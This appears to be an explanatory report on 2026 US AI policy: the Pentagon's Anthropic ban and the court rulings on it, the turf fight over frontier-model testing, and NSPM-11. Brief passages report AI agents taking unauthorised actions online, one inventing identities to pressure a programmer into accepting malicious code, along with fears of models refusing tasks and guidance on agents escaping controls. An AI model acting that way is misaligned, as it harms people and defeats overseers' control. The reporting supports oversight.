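Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress had aimed that law at hostile actors who tamper with equipment in secret, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

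The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch off Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

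Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the 2018 act does not require bad intent. He held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was a way for Anthropic to "manipulate" how the product works. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explained that the court also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive or subversive manipulation, not safety limits that an American company openly builds into its product.

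The two rulings conflict less on the technology than they seem to. Lin was mostly concerned with what a supplier can do after it delivers a model, and Katsas with what it does beforehand, during training. But they described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the military's use of Claude. Katsas wrote that restrictions encoded in Claude had already prevented it from doing tasks that government users requested. One known case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The public still doesn't know how often, if ever, Claude Gov refused a military request.

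The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. Michael's memo gives some support to both views, because he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

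On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

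### A ban with exceptions

In late April, while the Pentagon was defending the ban in court, White House officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around it and adopt new Anthropic models, including Mythos. One source told Axios that the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". Officials went over possible wording with companies in "table reads". The sources didn't know whether the guidance would settle the Pentagon's dispute or only make it easier for other agencies to work with Anthropic.

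The Pentagon kept using Claude during the phase-out, including to support operations in the war with Iran. It did so without the latest versions of the model and under older terms of service that both sides considered too restrictive. Those terms imposed more limits than the contract the Pentagon had rejected, which had two. This may explain why Michael complained on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management" and weapons development, which are much broader categories than the two limits Amodei had refused to give up. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview.

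The Pentagon's own NSA also kept its access to Mythos. A recently departed senior official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Military contractors faced changing instructions. In a mid-July letter, the Air Force told many of the largest to remove Anthropic products from all their software for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now, though it might change the guidance again depending on the litigation. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and said the order to purge Anthropic across the department was absolute. A contractor that had promptly obeyed the July letter would have paid for work that the Air Force no longer required in August.

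### Moving the Pentagon's work to other suppliers

On September 10 Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon had switched Maven, which helps analyse intelligence and suggests targets, months earlier. The Pentagon's technology office had ordered the removal on March 5 and allowed 180 days, until September 1, so the move would be about a month late even if it met Michael's new date. Other officials had already told The New York Times that close to 100% of military systems had switched, so the two figures may measure different things.

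By May, eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, had agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. On August 31 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department had originally planned to offer Claude there too.

Michael gave no figure for the cost of the switch, and no public estimate is known. He said the change had "been great". According to him, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. But he had pushed for the change, and the military's Claude had gone without updates for at least part of the year, so the comparison was probably unfair to Claude. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours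 on government systems. This official mostly blamed features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents or connect a model to an inbox, so the remark is weak evidence that the replacement models were worse.

The ban also hurt contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced cancelled contracts and might have to re-engineer products that contained Claude. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency with no role in the dispute.

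Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. But Harris and Cho note that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, which makes the $200 million Pentagon agreement look small. The court had suspended much of the ban by then, so these figures don't show what the full ban would have done. They suggest, though, that the Pentagon could not change Anthropic's mind by withholding its own business.

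### The October agreement for other agencies

GSA's October 27 agreement with Anthropic gave agencies a 40% discount on Claude, with no minimum purchase. It replaced an expiring offer of $1 per user with pricing based on usage. The agreement covers sensitive but unclassified work, according to Business Today.

Anthropic estimated that the deal could save the government $1 billion. If that sum is the discount, the company expected agencies to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list prices and pay $1.5 billion for it. The published terms do not give a period for the estimate, but Anthropic was clearly planning for far more government business than it had lost at the Pentagon. It also said that weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, when the president told every agency to stop using Claude.

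GSA was encouraging agencies to buy a product that the Pentagon had told a court was too dangerous for its own systems. The two policies are compatible if the only danger is that Claude might fail in combat, since a benefits office can tolerate a refused request. They are harder to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose models might contain backdoors, because a backdoor would also be dangerous at the Treasury.

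### What a supplier can control

Anthropic never decided which jobs Claude did for the military, and it couldn't see them. It influenced the system through the contract, the model's training and its decisions about whether to supply newer versions. Whether it could shut a model down depended on where the model ran. The company could not turn off a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, but in June it turned off Mythos 5 for every customer within hours of a government order. So Michael's fear of a sudden shutdown was misplaced for the installed Claude, though it was reasonable for a model that a supplier runs itself.

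A supplier's bargaining power also depends on whether the agency can switch to another supplier. The Pentagon could replace Claude for planning and intelligence analysis because Google, OpenAI and xAI were willing to sell to it. It had no ready replacement for Mythos, so the NSA got an exception and negotiated a contract without the "any lawful use" clause.

The Pentagon still faced supplier limits after changing suppliers. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work, yet it says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes these terms, which are at least as strict on paper as those the Pentagon refused from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted them because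 they leave the final interpretation to the government, but OpenAI's published principles don't settle who decides when the company and a commander disagree.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the government more leverage over all of these companies. Lawyers at The National Law Review think it could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or that sends out routine updates, and most software suppliers can do one or the other. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can now threaten a designation as well as buy elsewhere, although the threat will be weaker if other agencies are willing to keep buying from that supplier.

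Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. Buying from several companies makes it harder for any one of them to impose terms or leave the military without a model, but it does not help the agencies coordinate. By November the Pentagon was working mainly with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, the NSA had Mythos under a special arrangement, and civilian departments were buying Claude through GSA, each on different terms.

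## Commerce against the intelligence agencies over testing models

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic concerned a model that the military was already using. In May 2026 officials also fought over who should test models that companies had not yet released. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep testing them, while national security aides wanted the intelligence agencies to do a large share of the work.

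The office that tests unreleased models gets them before other agencies do, and it may get a less restricted version than any customer will. Developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the Commerce Department standards institute that houses CAISI. Evaluators need such versions because they can learn little about how good a model's attacks would be if it refuses to write them.

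Testing a model's hacking ability can easily become using it. A tester who has the model attack flaws that engineers have already fixed learns only whether it succeeds. But if the model breaks into the current version of a phone's operating system, the tester also learns of an exploitable flaw that the manufacturer may not know about.

### The announcement that disappeared

CAISI started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and its first partnerships, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the older partnerships were continuing in an updated form. The companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI can examine a model before and after its release. By May it had completed more than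 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The intelligence agencies could still take part under the agreements, which allowed testing in classified facilities and let experts from across the government join through a task force that CAISI convened. Commerce and its opponents were mainly fighting over who would run the tests and deal with the companies.

On May 8 CAISI took the announcement down. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found three days later that the link led to an error message, and afterwards to CAISI's general website. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials had told CAISI to remove the page while the White House worked out an executive order. No published account says anyone cancelled the agreements.

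Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in The Washington Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that the administration was "sharply split", and one of their sources called the dispute a "knife fight". The National Cyber Director's office had proposed a large model-evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce replied that CAISI already had a working test system and the specialists to run it, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a repost that quotes the Post at length. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that Commerce officials also argued that companies would stop volunteering if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon.

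The officials were also arguing about how strict the tests should be. Commerce had promoted a strategy friendly to industry, while some in the intelligence community thought testing should be mandatory. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that the government might treat new models somewhat like new drugs, letting companies release them only after proving them safe. Within hours Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, posted that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". A company that disliked regulation therefore had a reason to prefer Commerce as its tester, whatever it thought of CAISI's technical skill.

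Allies of the AI industry opposed the planned order as well. On May 21 Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* says David Sacks reportedly led the opposition to the original wording.

### The June 2 executive order

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) divides the work as follows.

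| Task | Who does it | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Gives advice through NIST's director |
| Decide that a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director | None stated |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Gives advice through NIST's director |
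| Choose the "trusted partners" that get a covered model early | The developer, together with the federal government | None stated |

The signed order does not mention CAISI, but Commerce did slightly better in it than it would have in the May draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two versions, found that only the signed one gave Commerce an advisory role. The Next Web had reported that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate, which is hard to reconcile with BGR's comparison.

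The order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence either. The National Cyber Director had wanted the new centre in the intelligence director's office, but Trump gave the central role to the NSA and routed it through the Secretary of War. Treasury, which has no history of testing AI models, gained a joint lead on the benchmark and a clearinghouse for software flaws.

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside the definition.

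Under the framework, a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners". News reports often shortened this to 30 days before public release, but the government's access can start earlier than that. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, 60 days before the public. The May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

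The order does not limit that access to testing, and it does not name the agencies that may have it. It calls for suitable rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but leaves those rules to the framework. An NSA team that received a model for assessment might therefore also be able to use it for other purposes, unless the rules prevent that.

A company can refuse to hand over its model, and Trump's order expressly rules out using this section of it to create a licensing or approval requirement. But companies can't stop the NSA from labeling a model as "covered." Christopher Koopman, head of the technology think tank Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA does this through a classified test that developers can neither see nor contest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also pointed out that there are no deadlines for an answer and that a covered model would be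 a strong candidate for export controls, which the ban on licensing doesn't mention.

The lawyers' concern soon looked justified. Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline. Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI released it publicly in July. The framework did not yet exist, so neither case shows how it works, but a developer that watched them would probably hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

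### CAISI stops publishing its reviews

In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of June 9, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government's own use. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

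The halt was partial. On July 17, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and modify) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Both publications made American models look good by comparison. Officials may have stopped only the reviews of American products, though nobody has published the instruction.

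CAISI was struggling by the autumn. The White House had removed its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the head of NIST was filling in as director and that the unit received only $10 million a year. Two former officials said its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political interference with its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

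The unit also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, whatever its level of ability. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams at the end of September, none of which was hiring.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. It briefed staff from some large developers the next day but did not plan to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that weren't invited didn't know what the framework contained. It was also unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether any foreign government could become one. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September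 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

One provision did become known when officials told the developers at the briefing that open-weight models were exempt. On the same day, Cairncross told a conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering ending the exemption.

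The exemption seems backwards, since a company can withdraw a hosted model but nobody can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. It probably matters little for Chinese models, because Z.ai was unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA and the government can test an open-weight model after release without permission. The gap is more serious for American open-weight developers, because early testing is the last chance to catch a problem before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a different worry among some of these companies, that being left out of a government review could lose them customers.

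On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models". He didn't say which companies the NSA was talking to or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, installing a copy on government computers, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks suggest that the NSA, which was already testing military networks with Mythos, saw the early-access programme partly as a way to get models to use, but they did not establish that the programme was running.

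In September the president gave private auditors a role in testing too. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on September 29 promising internal controls and independent outside auditors. The accord creates no new regulation, and Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Officials met the signatories again in early December, and the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company can dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes, so these audits can't replace a government test.

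### Is the NSA the right tester?

The NSA's supporters make a good case for having it test models' hacking abilities. The agency routinely breaks into well-defended networks, so its staff can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target or only in a laboratory. It also has relevant secret information. If a model finds a flaw that Chinese hackers are already using, the NSA may recognise it, while a civilian tester could easily miss its importance.

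Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools. In the same appearance, he said that Commerce should have a role too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). His argument supports giving the NSA access to new models, but it doesn't show that the NSA should also decide which of them the government treats as dangerous.

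Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, observed that AI companies also worry about chemical and biological weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. He wanted the intelligence agencies to take part in testing but not be in charge of it. CAISI has a chemistry and biology team, but it must share that $10 million with five other teams.

The NSA's conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because the agency could spend the 30 days collecting flaws in software that foreign governments use. Once the trusted partners receive the same model, they will find and repair some of the same flaws. The NSA would then have a reason to want few partners and a low threshold for the "covered" label, since it can ask to see every covered model early. It also has a reason to want the opposite, because it protects classified networks that run much of the same commercial software. Nobody has shown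 that the NSA has skewed a decision in either direction. CISA, which helps build the benchmark and advises on the label, could act as a check, but it was short of staff and got Mythos well after the NSA did.

Secrecy makes such a bias difficult to detect. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models on a published test, and publishing a test that used real, unrepaired flaws would reveal them to criminals. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept high-stakes results on faith in an institution.

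The published Kimi K3 assessment includes details that outsiders can check. The American and British testers gave the model 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own commands on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers warned that the overall score had a wide margin of error because it rested on a single benchmark, and that the simulated network had no active defenders. If the NSA had labelled a model "covered", its developer might never learn of such weaknesses in the evidence, because the government shares results only "as appropriate".

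Commerce predicted that companies would refuse to work with spy agencies, but little evidence supports this so far. Anthropic was working with the NSA before the order, and Kosiba described many conversations with frontier developers. However, after the events of June the companies had reason to fear the consequences of refusing, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they trust the agencies.

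### Separate jobs for the two bodies

Some politicians and analysts wanted to keep both testers. In a letter released on June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that private researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers. The order's wording is ambiguous, but his reading would give the director even more power than most commentators assumed.

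The government has since moved some way towards this arrangement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, including biological and chemical ones, and coordinates with the intelligence community. On October 16, CAISSI, CISA and an NSA centre jointly published advice on what to do when an AI agent breaks out of its controls, according to a summary in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The two sides can therefore work together, at least on guidance that doesn't take a model away from anyone.

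CAISSI had a smaller role in a more urgent matter. On December 2 the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about weaknesses that AI companies had found in some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that they concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat. Commerce did not join the statement, even though its standards institute writes the encryption standards for civilian agencies.

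Dividing the work by classification means that the two agencies' results can conflict. Suppose CAISSI's open tests suggest that a model is no better at hacking than its rivals, and the NSA's secret tests suggest that it is far better. The NSA may be right, because it knows more, but its director can apply the label without consulting Commerce. The order doesn't require anyone to explain the difference to the developer. A company also has two possible places to take a covered model, because CAISSI is officially industry's main contact for testing but the order doesn't say which office should receive the model.

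### The British institute

Britain gave the main job of testing models to a civilian body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, so it can draw on secret expertise without reporting to a spy agency. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the trends from its first two years. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced testing agreements with both the British and the American bodies, so at least one large developer was willing to let a foreign government's civilian testers examine its models.

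AISI has also published its own failures. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. An intelligence agency could have kept the same accident quiet much more easily if it had happened in a classified test.

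Money explains part of the difference, since AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts AISI with CAISI, which the administration has been able to sideline. But Britain had an easier problem. Most frontier developers are American, so AISI depends largely on foreign companies' goodwill, and it doesn't decide which models get an official label. American agencies were fighting over a test that could affect who gets a model and when, and they would have had less reason to fight over a purely advisory one.

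## Presidential rules for all national security agencies

On June 5, 2026, three days after his executive order on testing, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that comes closest to giving American security agencies common rules on AI. It should make it easier for agencies to get models, and it requires them to share some of what they build, but its public text doesn't rank the agencies. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the whole government, but it seems to have no power to rank them.

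The memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise". This means the Pentagon, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems (government computers for military, intelligence or classified work) or has another national security role. The last category is loose enough to include CISA or the Treasury. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the secretaries of the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, but not the Commerce Secretary.

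### What agencies have to share

Trump told agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. If no commercial product is secure or specialised enough, an agency may customise one or build its own. The next sentence of the White House text requires agencies to make "such technologies" available across the enterprise "where possible". In context, that phrase seems to cover tools the government has adapted or built, not a supplier's model that one agency has licensed. If so, the clause would not have helped CISA get Mythos in April.

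The duty to share is weak even for the government's own tools. Suppose the NSA customises a model to find flaws in the equipment that runs power stations, and CISA asks for a copy. The NSA could reply that sharing isn't possible because the model would reveal which foreign systems the agency is studying. That might be true, but the memorandum doesn't name anyone to check.

A second, more practical instruction gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War, the Energy Secretary and the NSA's director 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models that users can reach from several separate secure networks. For example, if an Energy Department laboratory had trained a model to read satellite pictures of reactors, a CIA analyst could use it without paying for a second one, though running it would still require chips. But the exchanges are for "mission applications common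 to the national security enterprise", so an agency could argue that its most specialised tools don't belong there.

Trump dealt with the chips separately, in the 90-day roadmap for "adequate access" to computing. His science adviser and OMB had to write it with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA, and include a test range for national security AI. Agencies would not need to be ranked if they all had enough computing power, but the new facilities depend on money from Congress, and the memorandum has no rule for dividing existing capacity in the meantime.

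The word "deconflict" appears only once in the memorandum, in reference to agencies' dealings with AI companies on security. Agencies must coordinate these dealings "when practicable" so that, for example, the NSA and the Energy Department don't each send a team to vet the same company's staff. Trump gave no similar instruction about operations that use the models.

### Several suppliers, and a way to drop one

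Trump's instruction to buy models from several companies makes it harder for agencies to share. Two agencies with different models can't easily reuse each other's tests, instructions or training, and one supplier's terms may allow a job that another's forbid. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to buy jointly or to agree on terms.

Trump's rule bars companies from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's approval, but it doesn't specify which official gives that approval or settles disagreements between agencies. Suppose the Pentagon and the Energy Department both use a model on a supplier's servers, and the supplier wants to retire the old version. The Pentagon might refuse because it has tested its planning software only with that version, while the Energy Department might want the new one because it finds more flaws. A supplier with spare capacity can run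 both, but otherwise one department has to go without the version it wants.

The memorandum goes furthest on contracts. As far as the law permits, the Secretary of War, the DNI and other agency heads, each for their own systems, must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. The rule also covers subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, lists the clause among its key points. Commentators widely read it as a response to Anthropic, although the memorandum never uses the phrase "any lawful use". It is unclear whether a company that lists forbidden uses in its contract would break the rule against being able to "prevent use" of a system.

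An agency head can grant a waiver of up to one year to keep a supplier that the agency would otherwise have to drop, if the supplier is needed for urgent operations, testing, threat intelligence or other critical work. The head must personally report the waiver to the science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days of granting it, but the memorandum does not give them a veto. One agency head could therefore drop a company while another keeps it, and both would be complying with the memorandum. The rule makes the kind of exception the NSA received for Mythos a regular procedure, and agencies do not have to publish their waivers.

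### No order of priority

The public text of NSPM-11 contains no guidance for choosing between agencies when a data centre can't run all their jobs. For example, a classified data centre might have room for only one more large job this week. The Energy Department wants to search the software that controls electrical substations, and a military command wants to compare thousands of supply routes for a deployment. Both belong to the enterprise, and both should have "adequate" computing. Trump didn't rank the missions, reserve a share for each agency, or name an official to whom the rejected agency could appeal.

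The two departments could take their dispute to the National Security Council, whose committees can pass it up to the president. That process would be sensible for deciding whether an agency may keep a forbidden supplier, but much too slow for managing a queue that changes every hour. The memorandum also does not change any agency's legal powers, so a department head who believes a statute assigns a job to their agency can keep arguing the point.

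Trump also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", which could contain an allocation rule. Such a rule could guide the people who run secret networks, but it would be less useful to a civilian department that didn't know how the rule applied to it.

The annex, the compute roadmap and a policy on governing AI were due by September 3. The exchanges and the new purchasing procedures were due by October 3. It is unclear which deadlines the agencies met. Trump didn't require them to publish the results, so a lack of public results wouldn't mean they were late. The Pentagon's new models on GenAI.mil fit the policy of using several suppliers, but they are weak evidence that Trump's instructions changed anything, because the department was already signing up other companies before the memorandum.

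### The committee that writes the governance policy

Trump gave the governance policy to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for military, intelligence and classified computers. He restructured the committee in another June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). A member of the National Security Council's staff chairs it, and it has four members: the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government, and a deputy to the NSA's director. Three of the four therefore come from the military or the intelligence community, including two from the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. The NSA also supplies the permanent staff. Commerce, the CIA, the National Cyber Director and CISA can only recommend advisers.

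The committee can issue binding directives to agencies that run national security systems. It could in principle require every agency to log its use of a shared model, or to cite the legal authority for each job. But Trump created these powers to protect computers from attack, and he barred the committee from impeding military or intelligence activities. An agency that lost its place in a queue because of a directive would surely argue that the committee had violated this limit.

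The CIA provides commercial cloud services that other intelligence agencies share. NSPM-12 left the CIA and the committee to negotiate how those services would be treated. The committee has binding powers but still has to negotiate over a shared cloud, so it would probably have to negotiate over a shared AI model too.

The one thing civilian departments gained from the arrangement was a report on how to give them cloud computing at the Secret and Top Secret levels. The committee had 90 days to deliver it and had to draft it alongside the AI roadmap. The report could matter more than the clause on sharing to a department such as the Treasury, which needs a cleared network before it can use any model on secret material.

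### How Biden's memorandum handled the same problem

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed on October 24, 2024. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden predicted that "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability" would replace many separate tools. He told the Pentagon and the DNI's office to plan for joint development and purchasing of general-purpose AI, so that several agencies could use the same system while keeping sensitive data separate.

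| | NSM-25 (Biden, 2024) | NSPM-11 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access | Joint development and purchasing of general-purpose AI | Government-built or customised tools open to others "where possible"; exchanges of data and models |
| Coordination | A group of agencies' AI chiefs | Joint tasks for named officials; no new group |
| Suppliers | A competitive market with a wide range of systems | Several suppliers, none able to disable a system |
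| Forbidden uses | Nine, in a public framework | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Ranking of agencies | None in the public text | None in the public text |

The AI chiefs of 11 bodies, including the CIA, the NSA, the Energy Department and Homeland Security, were to form a coordination group, led jointly by the chiefs from the Pentagon and the DNI's office. The group could "consider ways to harmonize policies" and had to report every year on how well the agencies' systems worked together. Biden gave it no power to settle disputes, and its two leaders, who represented the sides most likely to compete for a model, had no way to break a tie. But at its regular meetings, an agency could learn what the others were buying. Trump rescinded the memorandum without naming a successor to the group.

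NSM-25 also divided the testing of frontier models among agencies. Commerce's institute led unclassified tests, the NSA ran classified tests of the models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department tested for nuclear risks. Other agencies had to send their results to Commerce within 30 days. Officials fought over testing in May 2026 even though the presidential memorandum had already settled the matter on paper.

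A separate White House document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), listed the uses of AI that Biden prohibited. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's asylum claim. They also could not remove humans from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. Some of the bans were conditional. For instance, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

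The framework also listed "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before using AI for these, an agency had to compare the benefits with the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and arrange human oversight. Common rules make sharing easier because the operator of a shared model can refuse the same requests from everyone. Without them, the operator may have to apply the Pentagon's limits to one user and the FBI's to another. Trump's governance policy could restore a common list, but he didn't require it to.

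The old framework would not have prevented the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive, and it didn't forbid agencies from buying and combining Americans' data in bulk.

### Speed, safeguards and trust

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 argued that Biden's memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single suppliers. The second charge is mostly unfair, since Biden had asked for a competitive market and a wide range of AI systems. But there was a tension in his plan. Agencies that buy one general-purpose system together save money and can share their work, but they all lose access if the supplier withdraws it.

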